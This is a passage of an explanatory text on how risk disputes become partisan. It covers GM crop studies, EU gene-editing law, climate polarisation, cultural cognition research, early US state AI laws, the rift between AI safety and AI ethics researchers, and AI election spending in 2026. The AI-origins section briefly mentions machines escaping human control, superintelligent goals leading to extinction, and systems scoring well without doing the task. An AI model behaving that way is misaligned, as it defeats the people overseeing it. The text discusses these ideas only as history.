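Studies of conflicts of interest give this suspicion some support. Johan Diels and colleagues (2011) examined 94 papers on the health effects or nutritional value of GM products. Papers were more likely to favour the products if an author had professional ties to industry, but industry funding alone made no clear difference. About half did not disclose their funding. In 2016 Thomas Guillemaud and colleagues found a conflict of interest in 40% of 672 papers on how well Bt crops work or how quickly pests become resistant to them. Favourable results were 50% more common in those papers than in the rest.

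Neither pattern shows that anyone falsified results. Companies may test their most promising products or, as in the models of industrial selection, fund scientists whose methods already tend to give favourable results. The figures are a good reason to have company studies repeated independently, but not to reject them all.

Companies also controlled who could study their seeds. In February 2009, 26 American corn insect specialists complained to the EPA that purchase agreements prevented independent research on many important questions. They withheld their names from the public because they feared losing the companies' cooperation. The companies later agreed to allow more university research. Critics saw the restrictions as a reason to doubt all the published research, because a lack of published harm is less reassuring if the seller can decide who looks for it. This objection is weaker against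 G-TwYST and the other publicly funded trials.

### What the disputes were really about

Better studies have not ended the wider argument. The philosopher Daniel Hicks, who described the Indiana food co-op in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that safety disputes are often a proxy for disagreement over "food regimes", meaning political and economic ways of organising food production. Crops that raise output or cut costs suit a market-based regime. Many critics of that regime would object to GM crops even if studies found no harm to rats.

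Supporters of the crops can also use safety as a proxy for other issues, by citing a feeding trial in response to a complaint about seed patents or corporate power.

This helps explain why the disputes last, but specific claims about safety can still be false. Whether NK603 causes tumours does not depend on what anyone thinks of Monsanto, and Kenya's ban did harm if its main justification was wrong. The monarch research also suggests that people can settle a factual question without first agreeing about farming, since Sachs and Mellon favoured different food systems but could agree that someone should count the pollen.

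### Europe and the United States

American and European regulators had much the same evidence but wrote very different rules. In 1986 the US government decided that existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests could cover GM products. The European Community passed a separate law in 1990 that covered organisms based on how they were made. From 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the delay broke trade rules. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half have done so for all or part of their territory.

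GM varieties now cover more than 90% of US corn, soybean and cotton acreage, while the only GM crop European farmers grow is MON810, a Bt corn planted mainly in Spain. EFSA's *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post-market environmental monitoring report* describes the risk of MON810 pollen to butterflies and moths as "largely hypothetical", because nobody has identified a species sensitive enough to be at risk. EFSA still recommends keeping the corn 20 metres from protected habitats where vulnerable species may live. American regulators renewed their approval of Bt corn without requiring such a distance to protect monarchs.

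Trust and timing probably explain much of the difference between Europe and the United States. British ministers had insisted that beef was safe until March 1996, when they admitted that a cattle disease, BSE, had probably infected people. The first large shipments of GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn, and Pusztai spoke on television less than two years later. European shoppers saw little benefit in crops designed mainly to help farmers, and supermarkets soon removed GM ingredients from their own brands. American farmers had already adopted the crops, so a large group there had something to lose from a ban.

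Gene editing reopened the argument because techniques such as CRISPR can make a small change to a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the GM law. After years of negotiation, the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in December 2025, and Parliament approved the final text on 17 June 2026.

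Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes the two categories of plants that the new regulation creates. NGT-1 plants, which have a limited set of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, will be treated like conventional plants once officials check that they qualify. NGT-2 plants, which have more complex changes, will still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the GM rules. Parliament insisted that plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or make their own insecticide could not be NGT-1, however small the change to their DNA.

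That exclusion fits Hicks's theory quite well. A dispute about pesticides and industrial farming explains why weedkiller tolerance would be treated differently from drought tolerance, while the size of the genetic change does not. Parliament could also defend the exclusion on environmental grounds, given the experience with resistant weeds.

Both camps responded to the EU's regulation on new genomic techniques (NGTs) much as they had responded to earlier crops. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports support from 30 farming and food trade organisations. Opponents quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of abolishing minimum rights for consumers, plant breeders and food companies. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists patents and organic farming among the unresolved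 issues. The regulation will apply from 2028.

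## How a technical dispute becomes a dispute between political parties

Republicans and Democrats in the United States hold a similar range of opinions on genetically modified food but are far apart on climate change, although scientists have reached fairly clear conclusions on the main questions in both disputes. Much of the difference between the two issues comes from party leaders taking opposing sides on climate change but not on genetically modified food.

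### From leaders to voters

A technical dispute usually starts to become partisan when a few politicians adopt one camp's position because it suits local industries, donors or their existing beliefs about government. Their rivals then take the other side. Most voters never read a risk assessment, so they rely on leaders they already trust. Once most members of a party share an opinion, people treat it as a sign of party loyalty, and a member who disagrees risks friction with friends and colleagues.

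Political scientists disagree about how much leaders drive this. Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued in 1989 that party leaders divided over race after 1964 and voters followed. In *AIPolitics 18*, a 2026 newsletter, Saunders defends a rival account he published with Alan Abramowitz in 1998, in which leaders mainly made the choice clearer and voters moved to the party that matched the views they already held. To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and see whether they change their opinions or their party.

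Gallup's polls show roughly when the parties split on climate. In the late 1990s about half of each party said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about 75% of Democrats said so, compared with about 40% of Republicans. In 2021 the figures were 82% and 29%.

The voters' split therefore came after the industry coalitions and the congressional fights of the 1990s, which supports the idea that leaders moved first. Jon Krosnick and colleagues recorded an early stage of this split by interviewing Americans before and after President Clinton's campaign for a climate treaty in autumn 1997. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecuła later found that news stories had carried more messages about climate from Democratic leaders than from Republican ones, and argued that Republican voters were partly reacting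 against the Democrats. A warning from one party's leaders can therefore divide the public even if the other party's leaders say little.

The division may not be permanent. *Younger Americans are less politically polarized than older Americans about climate policies* (2024) reports a smaller partisan gap among younger Americans on climate policies, but not on other policies. They may keep their views as they age or come to resemble today's older voters.

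### Whom people see as an expert

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues developed the theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their groups' values. They classify people on two scales. "Hierarchical individualists" accept clear social ranks and dislike interference with private decisions, while "egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and more collective responsibility. Restrictions on industry threaten something hierarchical individualists value, so the theory predicts that they will doubt environmental dangers.

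In an experiment published in 2011, Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed about 1,500 American adults the photograph and credentials of an invented scientist with a doctorate, a post at a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants then read a book extract in which he called climate change an established danger, and others read one in which he called the evidence unsettled. Individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarians to call him an expert when he warned of danger, while egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to do so when he said the evidence was unsettled. The researchers found similar patterns for nuclear waste and concealed handguns.

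This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to settle a dispute by appointing distinguished scientists. But the experiment did not separate group loyalty from prior belief, so the participants may have been relying on what they already thought of the evidence rather than protecting their group. Someone who already thinks the evidence is weak has some reason to doubt a scientist who calls it conclusive, just as Nora in the earlier example lost trust in a laboratory that contradicted her.

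Critics also complain that the theory conflates culture with values, worldviews and political ideology, according to *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* (2020). Van der Linden (2017) argues in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion* that it wrongly predicted that telling people about the scientific consensus would drive them further apart.

### Does knowledge widen the gap?

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested the common belief that people would worry more about climate change if they understood more science. They asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. Participants also answered 14 math questions and some basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses.

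Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk of climate change at 7.4 on average, and hierarchical individualists rated it at 3.15. Across the whole sample, concern was only weakly correlated with science literacy (−0.05) and numeracy (−0.09). But as the combined literacy and numeracy score increased, concern rose slightly among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap was therefore widest among the people with the highest scores, and the same was true for ratings of nuclear power.

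These correlations are small. Knowledge accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in the hierarchical individualists' ratings and 0.6% in the egalitarian communitarians'. A single survey cannot show that learning science makes the two groups disagree more, since educated people differ from others in many ways, including how closely they follow politics.

Kahan and colleagues attributed the result to personal interest. One person's opinion has no measurable effect on the climate, but an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City may lose friends at work for expressing alarm about climate change, as may an English professor in Boston for calling it a hoax. In their view, people who reason well are better at finding arguments that keep them in good standing with their peers.

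Kahan, Ellen Peters and others later tested this with invented results from a study of skin cream. Among users, 223 improved and 75 got worse, while among non-users, 107 improved and 21 got worse. More users than non-users improved, but the rate of improvement was lower among users, at 75% compared with 84%. People who were good with numbers were more likely to see this. When the researchers presented the same numbers as a study of gun control, numerical skill no longer helped people whose politics favoured the wrong answer.

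Other researchers have struggled to repeat that result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand gave the test to 2,355 Americans, about twice the original sample, using gun control and four other political topics (*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, 2023). Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numerical skill improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, politics made a difference of 19 points among the less numerate and 2 points among the more numerate, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

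Stagnaro and colleagues list one independent replication, six failures and three mixed results, though at least one of the six teams thought it had reproduced the effect. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* page, from Kahan's side, says that one of the failed studies had too little statistical power and reports a successful replication of its own. Low power is a fair criticism of small studies but not of this larger one, whose researchers had also checked their choice of sample with one of the original authors.

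*Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) offers a better explanation for the climate dispute. Participants judged arguments for and against human-caused warming. Some had only 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a pattern of dots at the same time, which left little capacity for careful thought. Others could take as long as they liked. With time to think, people who accepted climate science agreed less with the arguments against it, and people who rejected the science agreed with them more. This was true both of Republicans who accepted the science and of those who rejected it, so extra thought strengthened their existing beliefs rather than their party's position. Party may still have shaped those beliefs earlier, for example through the news people watched.

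The 2012 pattern is fairly secure for climate, but it doesn't apply to every disputed technology. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, found it for stem cells and evolution but not for genetically modified food. *Understanding factual belief polarization* (2022) found that educated and politically interested people were more divided over the facts of global warming, but not of immigration. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked two groups of Americans about 17 topics that people believed to be politically divisive. Answers hardly differed by party on most of them, and climate was the strongest exception. Education alone is therefore unlikely to create a party split, but once leaders have created one, it may help people learn which side they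 are supposed to be on.

### Four triggers in early AI laws

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines AI policy in American states before the parties had clear positions on it, using a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022 and four case studies of AI regulation that became law between 2019 and 2022. The paper proposes four triggers that can turn a new issue into a party dispute: how legislators define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue falls into.

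| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the workings of software that scores defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent before AI reviews a video interview for a job | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 amendment | Reports on applicants' race from employers who rely only on AI to choose interviewees | Some Republicans opposed |
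| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their systems for discrimination and report the results | Party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Pause on new facial recognition for police and schools, with interim rules | Support from both parties |

The Idaho bill shows how much the definition of the problem can matter. Its supporters first said the software could be racially biased, and opponents denied the bias existed. The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, then emphasised that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. Legislators dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias but kept the requirement for public access, which they could all support without taking a position on race.

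In Illinois, the main change was in the policy tool. Few legislators objected to telling applicants about AI, but some Republicans thought the amendment's requirement to report race to the state would burden small businesses. The amendment also brought racial bias back into the debate.

Different people took part in the two Colorado debates. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the insurance bill or wanted it drastically changed, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI. Companies can also support regulation. In Idaho, the head of a trade group for bail insurers helped draft the bill, because software that lets more defendants go home without bail threatens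 the insurers' business.

Jacobson and colleagues call the choice of policy area "subsystem shopping". Policing divides the parties, but the facial recognition bill also covered schools, which made it harder to treat as a policing bill. In Idaho, a witness described an earlier lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. This helped legislators see the bill as being about government software in general.

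Early AI laws won support from both parties partly because neither party was yet closely associated with the issue, AI companies had not organised their lobbying, and many of the laws required little. The agreement may have been shallow, since some Democrats probably saw a notice requirement as a first step towards stricter rules, while some Republicans may have hoped no further rules would follow.

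Legislators in the survey also agreed on general aims. About 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties differed over methods, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. They also differed on policing, where 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans said the risks of police use outweighed the benefits.

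Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited (about 2%) took part, although they came from 44 states. Those who answered were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Only about 43 were Democrats, so percentages for that group have a margin of error of up to 15 points. The gap between the parties over policing is too large to be explained by this error, but the error could explain the gap over job automation, which 30% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought brought more risk than benefit.

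The case studies have a different weakness, which is that Jacobson and colleagues chose only enacted laws. If party conflict killed other bills, those laws make AI policy look more bipartisan than it was. The two Colorado bills also differed on all four triggers, so comparing them cannot show which trigger mattered most. The triggers are useful as a list of what to watch for, but they cannot yet be used to predict a vote.

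### Where the parties stand on AI

State politics has since become more partisan. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (2026), Denford, Dawson and colleagues examined 385 AI bills and found the most activity in Democratic-leaning states that were richer or had younger populations, while Republican-leaning states were generally less active. Their analysis did not account for the size of a state or its legislature, so some of the difference may reflect how many bills each state produces on any subject.

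Voters were much less divided over AI than over climate in polls from 2025. Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Pew found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The parties differed more over trust in the government, with 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats in the Pew poll having at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. Since a Republican was president, that gap may reflect views of the government more than views of AI.

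AI's effect on jobs could become more politically divisive. Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and found that many saw AI as a threat that would replace workers' skills and harm consumers. People with this view preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, and their beliefs already matched their politics to some extent.

Each party is also divided over AI. Saunders puts Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders among the Democratic critics of AI, and the investor Reid Hoffman and California's governor Gavin Newsom among its Democratic supporters. Republican critics include Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, while Vice President JD Vance and the investor David Sacks are supporters. Critics in the two parties use similar language about powerful companies but often want different laws. Support for restricting data centers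 also crosses party lines. In December 2025 Sanders called for a national pause on building them, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed limits on them.

These divisions have affected federal policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold some federal money from states. Almost every Republican senator had voted to let states write the kind of laws that a Republican president was now opposing. According to Saunders, voters still ranked AI well below inflation, immigration and healthcare as a priority. Many people therefore had no strong reason yet to learn their party's position.

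### Nuclear power and modified crops

Republicans and Democrats are divided over nuclear power, but less than over climate. In a 2025 Pew survey, 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats wanted more nuclear plants. Support had risen in both parties since 2020, while the gap between them barely changed. Party leaders have not taken clearly opposing positions either. Some Democrats who distrust reactors also want electricity without carbon emissions, and in June 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a bill to speed up reactor licensing.

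Modified crops have divided the parties even less. About four in ten people in each party told Pew in 2016 that modified foods were worse for health than other foods. McFadden (2016), in *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, did find Democrats more likely to accept that the foods were safe, but a simple theory based on support for business would predict a different pattern. *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science* (2013) argued that if conservatives doubted climate science only because they feared regulation of business, they should welcome modified crops. In its survey, belief in free markets predicted rejection of climate science but not opinions on the crops.

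American leaders never gave voters a clear party line on genetically modified crops. Congress passed a national labelling law in 2016 with votes from both parties, and President Obama signed it. A fierce dispute between camps can therefore last for decades without becoming partisan.

### What changes for risk assessors

When the parties disagree about a risk, a change of government can change who assesses it. In 2017 the EPA barred scientists who held its grants from its advisory committees, until courts ruled against the policy. In 2021 the Biden administration dismissed all members of two of the main ones, saying it wanted to restore their independence. The Trump administration dismissed their successors in January 2025. By law, no party can hold more than three of the five seats on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but in June 2025 Trump removed one of its Democratic members.

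A new government can also change what an agency has to calculate. The social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, was about $50 under Obama and between $1 and $7 in Trump's first term. It returned to $51 under Biden, and the EPA raised its own figure to $190 in 2023. Most of the drop under Trump came from two instructions, to count only damage inside the United States and to give less weight to future damage. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as $5.20 today, compared with 12 cents at 7%. Officials could follow both instructions without disputing any temperature record, but a reader who saw only the final figures might have thought the science had been overturned.

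The mandate of the government's AI assessors has also changed. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance told other governments, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety", and said he would talk about opportunity instead. Later that year, the Trump administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name does not necessarily change any test, but staff can infer from it which results their superiors are likely to welcome.

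Governments can stop an assessment by withdrawing its money and staff. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the several hundred contributors to the next National Climate Assessment, which federal law requires, after cancelling the contract of the firm that supported the work. Even a finished report may have little effect on a party that has already taken a position. Trump said "I don't believe it" when the 2018 edition, produced by 13 federal agencies, warned of heavy economic losses.

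Kahan and colleagues recommended that people with varied values present the evidence, so that nobody has to side with an opposing group to accept it. The idea has some support. Bago and colleagues cite research in which information about the effects of climate change influenced Republican voters more when it came from Republican leaders.

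## How the opposed camps on AI risk formed

Advocacy camps formed over AI before either American party took a clear position on it. Two research communities developed separately in the 2010s, and in 2023 they argued publicly over which dangers deserved attention. Investors who wanted faster development then organised against regulation, and by 2026 several camps were spending money on elections.

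### Two fields with separate origins

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the fear that machines might escape human control to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. The AI safety community took its main arguments from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that a system far more intelligent than people might pursue goals that led to human extinction. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned some of these worries into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from earning a high score without doing the intended task. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, add that effective altruism heavily influenced the field. Members of that movement try to do as much good as possible with limited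 resources, and many prioritize preventing extinction.

The AI ethics community grew out of research on how existing software treats people. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for identifying a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, began that year. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), the field gained momentum as systems in use began to do visible harm.

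Suppose a hiring program rejects qualified women. A safety researcher might say that its designers gave it the wrong objective and look for a better way to specify objectives. An ethics researcher might ask who chose the objective, whose past decisions supplied the data, and whether the rejected women can appeal.

Many AI ethics researchers say that work on unlikely catastrophes diverts money, talent and attention from harms that marginalised people already suffer. Some AI safety researchers complain in turn that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. The first complaint holds only if both fields draw on the same limited resources. A donor who cares only about extinction would not otherwise have paid for research on hiring software, but a legislator with time for one AI bill a year has to choose between the two sets of concerns.

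### The quarrel of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over that paper. Within days, she and her co-authors objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms that AI companies were already causing.

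Others questioned the signatories' motives. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* mentions a suspicion that Elon Musk, who supported the pause, wanted time to catch up with his rivals. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign. But in May the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

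*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the two camps' grievances against each other. Ethics researchers accused the safety community of assigning probabilities to catastrophe without evidence, drawing its members from a narrow and privileged group, and hijacking regulators' attention. Safety researchers complained that their critics dismissed the danger with insults rather than sound arguments.

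Bristow and colleagues think the main factual disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is over whether anyone will soon build an AI that people cannot control. The two groups also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers tend to prioritize people who are already badly off.

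The quarrel reached governments that November, at an AI safety summit in Britain. US Vice President Kamala Harris asked about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs: "is that not existential for her?"

### Do the two fields ignore each other?

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for the same dispute in 3,555 research papers from before July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers were all those published at the AIES and FAccT conferences since 2018. Safety research has no equivalent conferences, so they took the 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from the output, including preprints, of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

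A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it discussed the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high. Papers that scored high on both were called "critical bridging". Those that scored high only for discussing the other field's positions were "radical confrontation", and those that scored high only for combining concerns were "compartmentalized coexistence". Papers that scored low on both were "disengagement".

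| Type of paper | AI ethics | AI safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Critical bridging | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 24 | 48 | 72 |

The remaining 95.4% were disengaged. (The model did not score 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.) Only 91 papers, or 2.6%, discussed the other field's positions in any depth, and more of these tried to bridge the two fields than to discredit the other side. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. This difference may partly reflect where people argue, since the sample excludes social media and forums such as LessWrong, where many safety researchers post.

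Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that it had first put in one of the three rare groups. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the model was 0.48 on the first score and 0.38 on the second. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing, so the later figures are not fully independent of the model. They checked only 100 of the disengaged papers. Even if the model had classified all 100 correctly, by the surgeons' rule of thumb, up to 3% of its disengaged labels could be wrong. That would add about 100 engaged papers and still leave more than 92% disengaged.

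The word "disengagement" is a bigger problem, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, yet a paper gets the lowest scores just by keeping to its own subject. About 20% of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness, for example how to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier. None of the 91 engaged papers did. A researcher can work on that problem for years without any reason to discuss racial justice or human extinction.

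Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick 6,442 AI safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. Random pairing would have given about 51%, so chance doesn't explain the separation. But 51% of these researchers had published work that matched keywords from both fields. The reported percentages are consistent only if Roytburg and Miller excluded these people from the calculation or assigned each of them to one field.

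Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of researchers lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors from one field to the other. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this dependence comes from how researchers collaborate in general.

Neither study measured distrust or compared safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring fields. Bo and colleagues provide some evidence for ordinary specialisation. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, and found that those with technical backgrounds valued research on human subjects less and collaborated less across disciplines. Researchers seemed as divided by their methods as by their opinions about catastrophe. However, the study recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two communities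 together, which hostile researchers were probably less likely to attend.

Specialisation therefore probably explains most of the silence, and most of these researchers do not belong to an advocacy camp. The public quarrel involved far fewer people, but it could still affect the rest, because a researcher who never reads the other field's work may learn about it mainly from the quarrel.

### A camp for faster development

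In 2022, people who wanted to speed up AI began calling themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc, online. They gained a prominent ally in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, when the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay urging everyone to build AI as fast as possible. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized* (2023) describes his warning that regulation could create a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen also rejected much of the ethics community's work on bias and hate speech, which he saw as an attempt to impose a niche morality.

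The new camp's first big legislative fight was over SB 1047, a California bill introduced in 2024 by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to take precautions against mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from models that cost more than $100 million to train. Wang contrasts it with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a matter of safety, so a model could meet one document's standard and fail the other's.

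OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Musk. After the bill was amended, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes.

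The fight then moved to Washington, where the pro-development camp wanted federal law to override state rules. Companies could reasonably object to following 50 different laws, especially if the laws conflicted. Opponents replied that Congress had no comparable rules to replace them. A proposed ten-year ban on state regulation united groups working on catastrophic risk, civil rights and child safety against it, along with 40 state attorneys general from both parties. The Senate rejected the ban in 2025, but President Trump and congressional leaders were pushing another override in June 2026, according to Radio Free's *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026), which reproduces a release from the campaign group Demand Progress.

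### Labels as boundary work

The camps have given each other names that encourage audiences to ignore the people named. This is what Gieryn called boundary work, and it can be self-serving even when there is a good argument for the name.

"Doomer" refers to someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity, and suggests that the fear comes from temperament. Michigan Public used "AI Doomers" in a 2025 news report. People who use the label argue that nobody has shown in detail how existing systems would lead to extinction, and that probability estimates made without a record of similar events are guesses. People who fear extinction answer that nobody knows how to keep control of a system more intelligent than its makers, and that a record of such disasters would come too late to be useful.

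Ethics researchers often call claims about powerful AI "hype". They argue that many systems fail at the jobs they were sold for, and that a company can advertise a product by calling it dangerously powerful. Rapid progress since 2023 has badly weakened the claim that AI's abilities were an illusion, but not the point about advertising.

"Accelerationist" began as a name people chose for themselves, but critics now use it to mean reckless. The accelerationists' best argument is that delay also does harm, because if a useful medicine arrives a year late, the people it would have saved that year die. The critics' best argument is that the people who profit from a fast release do not bear most of the harm if it goes wrong.

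"Regulatory capture" usually means that an agency serves the industry it is supposed to regulate. In disputes over AI, it often refers to large developers asking for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 20% for one that takes in $10 million. This is a good argument against licensing every developer, but a weaker one against SB 1047, which exempted cheaper models and which several of the largest developers tried to stop.

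Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres popularised the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the pursuit of superhuman AI has roots in eugenics, and that these movements' beliefs influence which people and risks count. A community's history can affect what it studies, but whether people can control a future AI does not depend on who first worried about it. The label also groups effective altruists who want to slow AI with transhumanists who want to speed it up.

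All the camps want to keep the word "safety". Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared it to "election integrity", which everyone supports but defines differently. Wang calls it a boundary object, meaning an idea vague enough for groups to share without agreeing on a definition. This vagueness makes coalitions easier to form, but they can break up once somebody has to write a definition into law.

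### Did the warnings provoke the opposition?

The pro-development camp meets the three conditions for a countermovement fairly well. The people warning about AI had some success in 2023, including worldwide press coverage, a summit and a US executive order on safe AI. SB 1047 then reached the governor but did not become law. These rules threatened investors in start-ups and open-source models, and developers who would have to pay for tests or face lawsuits. The opposition also found powerful allies, including Vice President Vance and David Sacks, who became President Trump's adviser on AI. Those warning about AI had not won an overwhelming victory, so their opponents could still hope to influence policy.

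As with climate, the warnings about AI gave an existing opposition something new to oppose. The e/acc movement began before the pause letter, many technology investors had long disliked regulation, and some had already organised to resist rules on cryptocurrency. Andreessen's essay followed the extinction statement by a week, which is also consistent with the warnings having provoked the opposition.

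The ethics researchers who criticized the pause letter fit the theory less well. They also wanted tighter control of AI companies, so they were a rival movement competing for attention rather than a countermovement.

The next round of organising closely matched Meyer and Staggenborg's expectation that opponents' tactics would converge. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The newsletter Citation Needed reports that they modelled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Supporters of regulation responded with Public First, a network funded chiefly by Anthropic. It too has an arm for each party, as well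 as an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors.

### What the money did in 2026

Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Pro-development committees spent $27.9 million, and committees that favoured more regulation spent $44.4 million. The figures come from a tracker run by the publication Transformer, which collects new Federal Election Commission filings every six hours (Transformer, *About This Tracker*).

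A second count from the same filings, in White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), gives a similar total of $79 million spent by AI committees by 3 November, with $50.2 million of it helping Democrats. The two trackers may include different committees. Sums for single races are less certain. Gage reports that Leading the Future spent $3.2 million supporting one Senate candidate in South Carolina according to the filings, but $4.8 million according to press reports. Filings covering the final weeks were due on 3 December and could change the totals.

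These totals cover only spending that explicitly supports or opposes a candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised over $140 million by April. A lack of money therefore does not explain why the pro-development side spent less on candidates than its opponents did. AI money was also a small part of American election spending. FEC (2025) figures show that super PACs of all kinds spent $2.72 billion in the 2024 elections, which included a presidential race.

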